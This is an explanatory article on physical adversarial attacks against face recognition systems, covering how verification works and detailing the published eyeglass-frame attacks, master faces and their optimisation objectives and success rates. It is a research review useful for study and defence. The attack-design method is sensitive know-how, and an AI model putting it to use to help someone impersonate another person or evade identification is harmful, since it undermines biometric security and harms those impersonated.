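# Physical adversarial attacks on face recognition systems

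## How does a face recognition system decide who someone is?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images, usually to establish whether two images show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and approve payments, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to search for suspects. A physical adversarial attack on such a system changes the scene in front of the camera, for example with a printed spectacle frame, a sticker, makeup or a mask. The attacker uses a computer model to help design the change, which is meant to make the software fail to recognise the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. The research literature is about a decade old and still fairly small. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024.

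How these objects work depends on what the software does with an ordinary photo.

### From the camera to the embedding

At an automated border gate, a camera records an image of the traveller, and a face detector, usually itself a neural network, draws a box around the face. The face may be quite small. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of face recognition software. According to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a vendor's account of that test, one set of border photos used in it shows eyes that are on average 38 pixels apart. For an adult whose eyes are 63 millimetres apart, one pixel then covers about 1.7 millimetres of face, and finer detail in a printed pattern is lost.

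The software then aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates, scales and shifts the image until they sit in standard positions. Alignment removed about two thirds of the errors made by FaceNet, a Google model from 2015, raising its accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*).

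The aligned face then goes into a deep convolutional neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings (its parameters) come from training. The network outputs an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Embeddings of the same person lie close together, and those of different people lie far apart. Developers achieve this by training the network on large collections of labelled photos, adjusting its parameters a little at a time. One common set, MS1M-V2, holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. The trained network can also embed faces of people who were not in the training set, so a phone can enrol a new owner without retraining the network. After talking to developers, NIST (2020) attributed the large accuracy gains of those years to the adoption of such networks.

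### Comparing two embeddings

At enrolment, an operator or a device takes or accepts a person's reference photo and stores it, or its embedding. Recognition then compares the stored embedding with a new one. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows from the origin:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

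Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The traveller's passport photo gives (3, 4) and the photo at the gate gives (4, 3). The products add up to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A stranger who presents the same passport has the embedding (12, −5), of length 13. The products add up to 3 × 12 + 4 × (−5) = 16, so the similarity is 16/(5 × 13), or about 0.25.

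The gate needs a match threshold, the similarity score above which it treats two faces as the same person. With a threshold of 0.7, it admits the traveller and rejects the stranger. If the stranger puts on a patterned spectacle frame that moves their embedding to (12, 5), the similarity becomes 56/65, about 0.86, and the gate opens. This is impersonation, an attack in which the wearer tries to be recognised as a particular other person. In dodging, the wearer tries not to be recognised as themselves. For example, if a frame moves the traveller's embedding from (4, 3) to (4, 0), the similarity with the passport photo falls to 0.60 and the match fails.

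The example also shows that an impersonation succeeds only if it raises the similarity enough to meet the threshold. A frame that raised the stranger's similarity from 0.25 to 0.60 would have changed the embedding considerably, but this gate still would not have let the stranger through. With a threshold of 0.9, even the frame that reached 0.86 would fail.

### Error rates and the threshold

No threshold separates all pairs of photos correctly. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

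A system might give scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.58 to five pairs of photos that each show one person, and scores of 0.66, 0.41, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.12 to five pairs that show different people. A threshold of 0.7 would reject one genuine pair and accept no false ones, so the false non-match rate would be 20% and the false match rate zero. At 0.5, all the genuine pairs would pass along with one false pair, so the two rates would swap. At 0.9, three of the five genuine pairs would fail. For this reason, Patrick Grother, who administers NIST's tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy.

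A threshold set for one product can't be applied to another, because developers use different scoring scales. Some score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that none of these scores is the probability that two faces match. Comparing attacks on two systems requires knowing the false match rate at which each was running.

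Even within one system, a fixed threshold produces different error rates for different groups of people. With one algorithm in NIST's slides, searches for women who were not in the database produced false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. Part of the gap arises because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances of a false match. The rest arises because the algorithm is worse at telling East Asian women apart. Results from an impersonation experiment with one attacker and one target may therefore be a poor guide to other pairs.

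### One claimed identity, a gallery, or a fixed list of names

The border gate performs verification, a one-to-one check of whether a face matches the single identity claimed. A police watchlist system performs identification, a one-to-many search for a face in a stored gallery. Identification is harder because a person who is not in the gallery must score low against every entry. If each comparison had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search of 10,000 entries would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a search of a million entries about 63% of the time. Operators of large galleries therefore need either a stricter threshold or a human reviewer.

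At aircraft boarding, where false alarms must be rare and staff seldom intervene, a face recognition system applies a high similarity threshold. In a criminal investigation, the software may apply no threshold and instead list the most similar faces in order for an officer to examine.

Several early attack papers tested a closed-set classifier rather than either of these. A closed-set classifier is a network that must choose among a fixed list of names. It computes one raw score per name and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With three names and raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the percentages are roughly 67, 24 and 9, and the first name wins. An attacker who raises the second raw score to 2.1 changes the answer, although the second name still has less than half of the total. Because the list has no entry for "none of these", a stranger also receives somebody's name.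 A verification system accepts a match only if the score passes a fixed threshold, so success against a short list of names is weak evidence that the same object would fool a verification system.

### How accurate are current systems?

Developers submit algorithms to NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, an ongoing test. The table gives the results for one-to-one comparison that Neurotechnology reviewed on October 19, 2026, when NIST listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology, which has its own entry in the test, calculated the medians. The last two columns are false non-match rates.

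| Photos compared | False match rate | Best algorithm | Median algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
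| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithm fails to match a visa photo with a border photo of the same person about once in 700 comparisons, at a setting that wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between different people. Error rates vary widely between algorithms. On pairs of border photos, the median error rate is nearly 17 times the best, and in an earlier edition the algorithm in 112th place missed 1.08% of genuine matches, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Errors also depend on how the photo is taken. Even the best algorithm misses one genuine match in 30 on the kiosk photos, which are taken without supervision and many of which show faces tilted downwards or partly out of the frame.

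An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC was among the leaders in one-to-many search in the July 2024 report. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), it missed 0.15% of people who were in the gallery and gave false alarms in one of every thousand searches for people who were not. In August 2026, another vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced top results in a newer edition of the test.

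All of these false match rates describe people who were not trying to look like anyone else. At a rate of one in a million, a randomly chosen stranger of the same sex will hardly ever pass, but a stranger using an object designed to fool the system could pass more often.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong output. The attacker finds the alteration using the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each adjustable number went up slightly. Developers use the gradient in training to adjust the network's parameters while the photos stay fixed, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels. The attacker changes each pixel in the direction that moves the similarity score the desired way, and repeats this step many times. Small effects add up because an image has so many pixels.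 A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 brightness values. If each value moved the score by only 0.00001 per brightness level, shifting every value two levels (out of 256) in the helpful direction would add 0.75 to the score, far more than the stranger at the gate needed. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by about 0.004, because most of its effects cancel. The effects don't add up this neatly in real networks, so the attacker has to repeat the step, but their accumulation explains why people can overlook a change that makes a network give the wrong output.

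That calculation assumes a digital attack, in which the attacker edits the pixels of an image after the camera has recorded it. In the notation of Wang and colleagues the altered image is x + δ, where x is the original and δ a faint pattern over the whole picture. A physical attack changes the scene before the camera records it. Nobody can wear a faint pattern that also covers the background, and printers and cameras would lose most of it anyway. The physical attacker works with an adversarial patch instead, a visible pattern that occupies one region of the image and that the attacker optimises to change the model's output:

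altered image = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Here M is a mask with the value 1 where the object sits and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern. The attacker can't change most of the pixels but can change the rest as strongly as ink allows. Researchers often apply the formula in software first, by pasting the pattern into stored photos. Success at that stage is still a digital result, because no one has yet printed the object or worn it in front of a camera.

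Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model, which is normally the case with a commercial product. The attacker can then use a query attack, which involves submitting images to the model and using its answers to improve the pattern. Alternatively, the attacker can design the pattern on a surrogate model that they do have and rely on transfer, which is the success of an attack designed on one model against another. An attacker can use any of these methods to design a spectacle frame.

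Disguises and photos of another person can also fool a camera, but they are not adversarial attacks in this sense. An ordinary disguise hides parts of the face, so the software has less information to use, but current software still works rather well. According to Neurotechnology, digitally added face masks raised the best false non-match rate for visa and border photos only from 0.15% to 0.72% in NIST tests up to March 2023. An ordinary disguise also gives the wearer little control over whom they resemble. Someone who holds up a photo of the target has that control, but the recognition network is correct to match it, because the face in the picture is the target's. A liveness check is meant to stop this trick by testing whether a live, undisguised face is in front of the camera.

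Researchers do not fully agree on which attacks count as adversarial. Kilany and Mahfouz list eyeglasses with replayed videos and 3D masks as "spoof attacks" and keep the word adversarial for changes that people cannot see, while Wang and colleagues count glasses, hats and stickers as adversarial when they carry an optimised pattern. The second usage is more helpful here because it is based on how the attack works and suggests an experiment, in which the same person wears a frame of the same shape and size with an arbitrary pattern. If that frame works equally well, the optimised one was only acting as a disguise.

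## What does the attacker want, and does the system verify or identify?

An attacker who wants to avoid recognition needs a different pattern from one who wants to pass for someone else, even if both print their patterns on the same glasses frame. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) called these goals dodging and impersonation. Most later papers kept these names, although Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation".

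Write f(x) for the embedding that the network computes from a photo x. Let x_adv be the new photo of the wearer with the object on, x_self the stored photo of the wearer, x_target the stored photo of the target, and τ the match threshold. The goals are then:

impersonation: maximise similarity(f(x_adv), f(x_target)); success if the result is at least τ

dodging: minimise similarity(f(x_adv), f(x_self)); success if the result is below τ

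Some papers use distance instead of similarity. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) scales every embedding to length 1 and uses the squared distance between two embeddings. That distance equals 2 − 2 × similarity, so both versions lead to the same pattern.

### Four combinations of goal and task

| Case | What the attacker must achieve | Who would want it | What counts as success |
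|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation in verification | Reach the threshold against the one claimed person | A thief with someone else's phone or passport | The system accepts the false claim within the permitted tries |
| Dodging in verification | Fall below the threshold against one's own reference photo | Hardly anyone | The system rejects a true claim |
| Impersonation in identification | Reach the threshold against a chosen person and outscore every other entry | An intruder posing as an employee, or someone laying a false trail | The system returns the chosen name |
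| Dodging in identification | Fall below the threshold against every stored photo of oneself | Someone on a watchlist, an applicant for a second identity, or someone avoiding tracking | The system never returns the wearer's name |

Dodging a one-to-one check only locks the wearer out. For example, someone whose glasses keep their own phone from recognizing their face has to type in the passcode.

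Dodging is useful against searches. Kilany and Mahfouz mention agencies that use face recognition to catch people applying for several passports or driving licences under different names. Such an agency compares the applicant with the photos it already holds, and a fraudulent applicant wants the search to find nothing. But the altered photo then becomes the reference on the new document, so the applicant's face has to match it at the next border check.

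When investigators review a list of candidates without a threshold, a dodger has to stay off the list. Slides by Grother contrast reviewing up to eight candidates with reviewing only those above a threshold. In his example, only one of the eight passes the threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines the miss rate of a search as a function of the gallery size, the threshold and the number of candidates examined. Ordinary disguises do a poor job of keeping someone off the list. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people, and 15 algorithms from about 2023 ranked it first for later photos of him, including one in sunglasses and one with his head turned 60 degrees.

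A candidate list can also expose an impersonator. A face altered to resemble the target may still resemble the wearer, and *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out that the wearer's real name may then come second. Kwon and Zhang (2025) argue that dodging is the better goal for privacy in *MASQUE*, a method that adds makeup to photos before people post them online. The searcher's gallery may not contain the target, so resembling the target may achieve little. Impersonation can also throw suspicion on a real person.

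### Why impersonation is usually harder

Many networks produce embeddings of 512 numbers. If these pointed in random directions, two unrelated faces would have a similarity of about 0. We can estimate how far the scores would spread by scaling both embeddings to length 1 and rotating the axes until the first axis points along the target's embedding. The similarity is then the first entry of the stranger's embedding. The squares of its 512 entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/512, and the typical size of an entry is 1/√512, or about 0.044.

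Match thresholds are far above this typical spread. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives distance thresholds for recent models that correspond to similarities of about 0.30 at a false match rate of one in 1,000 and 0.37 at one in 10,000. An impersonator who starts near 0 has to raise the similarity by more than eight times the typical spread to reach 0.37, while a dodger only has to bring it below 0.37.

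A dodger may have to move as far as an impersonator. Suppose an ordinary new photo of the wearer scores 0.7 against the stored one, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. The threshold of 0.37 is at 68 degrees and an unrelated face is at 90, so both attackers have to move about 22 degrees. But the dodger can move in almost any direction away from the stored photo, while the impersonator has to move toward one particular point. A random change to the embedding, twice as long as the embedding itself, would typically cut the dodger's score from 0.7 to about 0.31, which is below the threshold, but would leave the impersonator's score close to 0.

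Sharif and colleagues tested a commercial service that they had trained on ten people. For several images, digitally adding randomly coloured glasses was enough for dodging, but impersonation required a search for the right colours.

A strict threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Bad lighting has the same effect because it lowers the scores of genuine matches. Impersonation is easier for an attacker who already looks like the target, because their similarity score starts well above 0.

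### One face can match two people

On a fixed list of names only one name can win, so a successful impersonation is automatically a successful dodge. With embeddings and a threshold this no longer holds. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, a face halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and scores 0.71 against both, well above a threshold of 0.37. (Morphs rely on the same fact.)

Zhou and colleagues tested how often photos altered to impersonate someone else also stop matching the original person. They made faint digital changes to photos so that a small network called MobileFace would mistake the person for someone else. On MobileFace, 99.2% of the altered photos no longer matched the original person. On two networks that the researchers had not used to design the changes, only 2.2% and 18.2% stopped matching, although the photos passed for the target 25.6% of the time on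 average. On unseen models, then, hiding the original person was harder than passing for the target, at least for photos designed only to impersonate.

The researchers then removed the weakest parts of each change and used the freed pixels for dodging. This raised the escape rates to 7.3% and 36.4% and left impersonation at 26.6%. Someone who wants to enter as an employee without being matched to a watchlist has to both impersonate and dodge, so the impersonation success rate alone is a poor measure of their chances.

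### Large galleries

In a search, every entry in the gallery is another chance of a false match. The 63% chance of a false alarm in a million-person gallery, at a false match rate of one in a million, comes from

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

which assumes that the comparisons are independent. The searcher cannot choose whose name comes up. This helps an intruder at a staff entrance who needs to match any employee, but the chance of matching one chosen person is still one in a million. To bring the chance of a false match in the whole search down to one in 1,000, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in a billion. The stricter threshold that this requires makes dodging easier.

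The calculation also assumes that one rate fits every pair of faces. NIST (2022) replaces it with a product over demographic groups:

chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − m₁)^n₁ × (1 − m₂)^n₂ × …

Here n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery and m₁ is the rate at which the searched person falsely matches them. If that rate were five in a million and the gallery held a million people, all from the person's own group, the chance would be 99.3% instead of 63%. NIST adds that some algorithms do not follow this kind of formula as the gallery grows, so an operator has to measure the rate at the actual gallery size.

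### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success. With the 2016 glasses, two of the six impersonations worked in only about 16% of photos. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. Sharif and colleagues suggest that such a rate may be enough against an entrance that allows unlimited tries. But both impersonations fell to 0% when the researchers required a minimum confidence score, and retrying does not help if every score stays below the threshold.

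Consecutive video frames show the same face, pattern and lighting a fraction of a second apart, so they are not independent attempts. If a pattern works in one head position out of six and the wearer keeps still, all five frames in a sequence give the same result, and the chance of success remains about 16%. The photos in the 2016 experiment were taken in one room without exterior windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance from the camera. The 16% is therefore the share of those photos in which the attack worked, and the chance of success on a new visit could be quite different.

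A limit on attempts caps the gain from retrying. Under the same assumptions, an attacker has a 16% chance of success with one try and 29% with two. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider limits of 5, 10 and 30 tries and note that a system may reset the limit periodically, so an attacker can wait and try again.

Each additional frame gives a surveillance camera another chance to recognize someone trying to dodge it. If a person escaped recognition in 97% of frames, with each frame independent, they would get through 100 frames without a match only about 5% of the time. *Invisible Mask* (2018), which describes a device that shines infrared light on the wearer's face, tested whether the wearer could evade detection throughout a video. A volunteer turned his head as far as he could for five seconds, and the software did not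 find a face in any frame. This is stronger evidence of dodging than a high average over separate photos, although it comes from a single short clip.

### Matching anybody who is enrolled

An attacker who has picked up a stranger's phone may not know what the owner looks like, but could try a "master face", an artificial face image designed to match as many different people as possible. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues studied the usual way of making one. An image generator produces candidate faces, a program counts how many people in a database each one matches, an evolutionary algorithm varies the best candidates, and the process repeats. They suggested that master faces come from crowded regions of the embedding space.

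There is some reason to expect such regions. If embeddings were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, a false match rate of one in 10,000 would correspond to a similarity threshold of about 0.16. The models tested by Terhörst and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.37, so real faces produce high scores far more often than random directions would.

According to *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023), an early set of nine master faces by Shmelkin and colleagues matched 43.82% of the 5,749 people in LFW, a standard test collection. The same paper describes nine altered versions of a photo of Albert Einstein, which looked identical to a human viewer but matched different groups of people.

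Terhörst and colleagues tested the original master faces from two research groups on six newer models and three datasets. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, each face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, whereas Shmelkin and colleagues had reported 17% to 22% for people not used in the design. An ordinary stranger's face would match about 0.1%. The master faces did no better on LFW, even though their designers had used large parts of it, which suggests that the faces depended on weaknesses of particular older models.

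The same paper gives a geometric argument. If a model separated all identities perfectly, the number of people who fit into the embedding space would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number that one master face can match would grow only with the cube of that number. At 512 dimensions, the share that a master face could match would be negligible. Terhörst and colleagues calculated this only for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated to higher dimensions. Real models also do not separate people perfectly, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the argument.

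Paik and colleagues accept that master faces transfer poorly, but they found a way to fit them to a model without access to its internals. Some operators buy their face recognition from a cloud service, and an attacker can buy access to the same service. Paik and colleagues used the similarity scores of many pairs of photos to work out how the embeddings lie relative to one another. They then looked for the most crowded regions and generated faces to match.

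The best result was against an open model at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Five of the attack faces matched 0.076% of the LFW photos, compared with 0.008% for five random faces, a 9.5-fold gain. LFW has only 13,233 photos, so this is about ten matches at most, which makes the exact multiple uncertain. Against a commercial service, at the same setting and number of tries, the gain was 6.6-fold on LFW but only 1.75-fold on another dataset.

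These rates are very low for a single phone, but the chance of a match rises when a system compares each face with a whole gallery. At the commercial service's LFW rates, five tries at an entrance with 1,000 enrolled people would produce a match about 37% of the time, compared with 7% for random faces. On the other dataset, the figures would be about 13% and 8%. Paik and colleagues tested only digital images. Nguyen and colleagues had simulated showing master faces to a camera and found that the faces could generally still match, but a real entrance may also have a liveness check.

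## How do printed eyeglass frames fool face recognition?

Sharif and colleagues chose eyeglasses for their 2016 attack because an ordinary printer can produce the front of a frame and because many people wear glasses anyway. A wearer who is misidentified can plausibly blame the software. The attack is white-box, so the researchers could compute how each colour on the frame would change the network's output.

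The researchers attacked three closed-set classifiers. One was VGG, a published 39-layer network trained on about 2.6 million photos of 2,622 celebrities. They could not test glasses on those celebrities in person, so they adapted VGG into two classifiers that could also recognize people from their laboratory. The smaller one covered ten people and the larger one 143. Both kept the first 37 layers of VGG and had a new final part trained on about 40 photos per person. The smaller classifier identified the right person in 97.43% of new photos, and the larger one in 96.75%.

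### Finding the colours

After alignment, the frame covers about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. That is roughly 3,260 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can set about 9,800 numbers.

Write A(x, p) for the photo x with the pattern p on the frame. The classifier gives every name on its list a probability, and an impersonator tries to minimise

loss = −log(probability of the target's name)

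With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when the target's probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. An attacker who only wants to avoid being recognised maximises the loss for their own identity instead.

The search starts from a frame in a single colour, such as yellow, and follows the gradient of the loss downwards for up to 300 steps:

p ← p − α × gradient

Here α is the step size. This procedure, gradient descent, may miss the best pattern, but it usually finds one that is good enough.

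Dodging with digitally added frames succeeded in every test on all three networks. Impersonation succeeded in every test on the two networks with shorter lists of names, and in 91.67% of attempts on the one with 2,622 names. The researchers suspect that on such a long list, other people's faces lie between some wearers and their targets, so the pattern has to shift the network's answer past several wrong names to reach the right one.

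### Why faint changes to the whole face fail on paper

The researchers also tried changing the whole face in software, and every attempt succeeded. These changes averaged 1.7 brightness levels per pixel, probably too faint for people to see. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times the size of the change.

Large errors do not always ruin an attack, because random errors partly cancel. *ADVHAT* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019), a paper about printed stickers for hats, describes an earlier experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and still fooled an image classifier. Kurakin's team could print the entire image, but an attacker can't reprint their own skin. A frame is a separate object that an attacker can print, and its colours can differ from those of an ordinary frame by far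 more than 22.9 levels.

### Making one pattern work in many photos

A pattern optimized for one photo may fail in the next if the wearer moves or changes expression. Sharif and colleagues took a set of photos of the wearer and searched for one pattern that lowered the total loss over all of them. At each step, they also moved the frame by up to three pixels and rotated it by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip.

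The general name for this approach is expectation over transformation. The attacker lists the conditions that the object will meet, such as positions, angles, distances and lighting, and minimises the average loss over them:

minimise over p: E over t in T of loss(A_t(x, p))

T is the set of conditions, A_t(x, p) is photo x with pattern p as it would look under condition t, and E is the average over those conditions. The computer can't try every condition, so it draws a few at random at each step and averages their gradients.

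Suppose pattern 1 gives the target a probability of 90% in one head position and 10% in four others, while pattern 2 gives 60% in all five. An attacker with only a photo of the first position would choose pattern 1. An attacker who averages the loss over photos of all five positions would choose pattern 2, because its average loss is about 0.5, compared with 1.9 for pattern 1. Averaging only helps with conditions that the photos cover. If none were taken in bright light, the pattern may fail near a window.

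### Smooth and printable colours

Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so Sharif and colleagues added a penalty for them, called total variation:

TV(p) = Σ √((p[i, j] − p[i+1, j])² + (p[i, j] − p[i, j+1])²)

The sum runs over all pixels of the pattern, and i and j give the row and column. In a single row, the formula adds up the sizes of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightness 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a total variation of 0.3, and a row with 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 has 0.9. Minimising this penalty produces soft patches of colour, which also look more like the pattern on a real frame.

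Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. The researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the colours in the photo to 30 representative ones. The non-printability score of a colour c is the product of its distances to all of these:

NPS(c) = |c − c₁| × |c − c₂| × … × |c − c₃₀|

Suppose a printer can produce only three colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1: near-black (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), dark red (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and yellow-green (0.7, 0.9, 0.1). A colour's score is the product of its distances from these three. Dark red scores zero because one of its distances is zero. A slightly browner red (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has distances of 0.61, 0.1 and 0.7 and scores 0.04. A vivid orange (1.0, 0.5, 0.1) has distances of 0.98, 0.5 and 0.5 and scores 0.25, so the search tends to avoid it.

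With 30 colours, however, a colour 0.6 away from each of them would score 0.6³⁰, or about 0.0000002, even though the printer could not match it. A colour 1.1 away from each would score about 17. The penalty therefore acts mainly on extreme colours. This may explain why Komkov and Petiushko found that dropping the score from their own method made no difference.

Printers also shift the colours they can print. Sharif and colleagues recorded how each colour they requested came out, then requested the one that came out closest to the colour they wanted.

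The full objective for impersonation is

minimise over p: Σ over x in X of loss(A(x, p)) + κ₁ × TV(p) + κ₂ × NPS(p)

X is the set of photos of the wearer, and NPS(p) is the sum of the scores of all pixels. The weights κ₁ and κ₂ were 0.15 and 0.25. The researchers found that these values worked, but they could not try many others because 300 steps with about 30 photos took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop.

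### The 2016 test with three wearers

Three of the authors wore the glasses. They printed each pattern on glossy photo paper for about 22 US cents, cut it out and attached it to real glasses. In the controlled indoor setting described earlier, they kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each wearer had five sessions of 30 to 50 photos: one without the frames, to design the patterns, then two for dodging and two for impersonation. The percentages below are shares of photos.

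| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97.22% | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | First author (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
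| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, an impersonation succeeds only if the target's name ranks first with a probability of at least 0.85 on the smaller network or 0.90 on the larger. This requirement lowers the average impersonation rate from 68% to 54%. The thresholds were not very strict. On the larger network, 0.90 still gave a false match rate of 0.4%, compared with 0.0001% in NIST's border-photo tests. A threshold that excluded all false matches on that network would have accepted only 41.42% of genuine users.

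On the ten-person network, the first author failed to dodge recognition in every photo when he wore frames of the ordinary size, which covered 6.5% of the image. He needed frames that covered 10%. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only wearer who had glasses on in the training photos.

If that explanation is right, it also affects the table row for the second author, whose target on the same network was the first author. An ordinary pair of glasses might have made her look somewhat more like him to the network. The researchers checked that the network recognised all three wearers without glasses, but they did not report testing them in the same frames with an arbitrary pattern. The 2016 experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the optimised colours from the effect of wearing glasses.

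### Frames drawn by a neural network

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues returned to the problem in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). They wanted frames that looked like real products, which is hard to express as a formula, so they trained a neural network to draw frames from examples. They called the method adversarial generative nets.

The attack uses three networks. The generator turns 25 random numbers into a picture of a frame, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture of a frame is real or generated. The third network is the face recognition model under attack, which stays fixed while the other two take turns learning. The generator learns to draw frames that the discriminator classifies as real and that also make the recognition model give the wrong name.

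For impersonation, the second part of the generator's task is to maximise the target's probability minus the sum of all other probabilities. If the target's probability is P, the others add up to 1 − P, so this quantity equals 2P − 1. Each update of the generator then combines two directions:

update = κ × (towards realistic frames) + (1 − κ) × (towards the wrong name)

The researchers set κ to 0.25, which gave three quarters of the weight to fooling the recognition model.

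To collect examples of real frames, the researchers ran 430 image searches and downloaded 26,520 pictures, some of which showed cups and vases. They used a classifier to select 8,340 pictures of glasses on a white background. They then transferred the colours and textures to one fixed frame shape, making two images from each picture, and adjusted the colours to what their printer could produce. They trained the generator on these 16,680 images until it could draw plausible frames, and only then trained it to fool face recognition.

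This time the researchers also checked whether ordinary glasses caused errors. They attacked two classifiers built on VGG and two built on OpenFace, a much smaller network. For each network, one classifier recognised 10 people and the other 143. When the researchers digitally added ordinary frames to photos, the VGG classifiers at first misidentified people in 7.81% and 26.87% of cases, so the researchers added photos with glasses to the training data of all four classifiers. After that, ordinary frames let people dodge recognition in 3% and 5% of cases on VGG and in 14% and 22% on OpenFace, and made them pass for a chosen target in at most about 1%. Although this check was only digital, it suggests that success rates well above these figures come mostly from the optimised pattern.

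### Results with the new frames

Three of the researchers again wore the glasses, this time with the patterns fixed to a 3D-printed frame. They moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, and the team classified every third video frame, about 75 per attack. Dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method on the same networks.

The older method's lower average is almost entirely due to one wearer, the first author. It achieved 0% on three networks and 36% on the fourth for him, but averaged about 95% for the other two wearers. He was also the one who needed larger frames in 2016. The new method raised his results to between 81% and 100%.

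For impersonation, the paper reports an average of 70%, against 31% for the older method, although the twelve results in its table average about 68%. When an impersonation failed, often because the pattern contained colours too extreme to print, the researchers picked another target at random. They tried 22 targets to get the 12 results, and counting the ten abandoned targets as zero would lower the average to about 37%. The table gives the older method's results only for the 12 targets that the researchers kept, so the older method did not get the same chance to change targets.

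Requiring a minimum probability again made impersonation harder. With that threshold, an average of about 37% of video frames passed for the target, and in four of the twelve cases none did.

In another test, the wearers kept still while a lamp varied the light from about 110 lux, roughly that of a dim corridor, to 850 lux, roughly that of a bright shop. The researchers had measured how the printed colours changed with the light and accounted for this in the design. Dodging succeeded in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%. When they left lighting out of the design for the first author, his dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. This illustrates the limit of expectation over transformation, which makes a design robust mainly to the changes it includes.

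On the VGG networks, each degree the head turned up, down or sideways also multiplied the attack's odds of success by about 0.94. At 10 degrees, the odds were a little over half their face-on value, so an attack that worked 90% of the time from the front would work about 83% of the time. On the OpenFace networks, tilting the head up or down made the attack more likely to succeed.

### Do people notice the frames?

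To test whether the new patterns looked real, Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 15 real and 15 attack patterns, all on the same frame shape, and marked each one as real or made by an algorithm. Participants marked the real patterns as real 61% of the time, compared with 45% for the new patterns designed for printing and 34% for the equivalent patterns from 2016.

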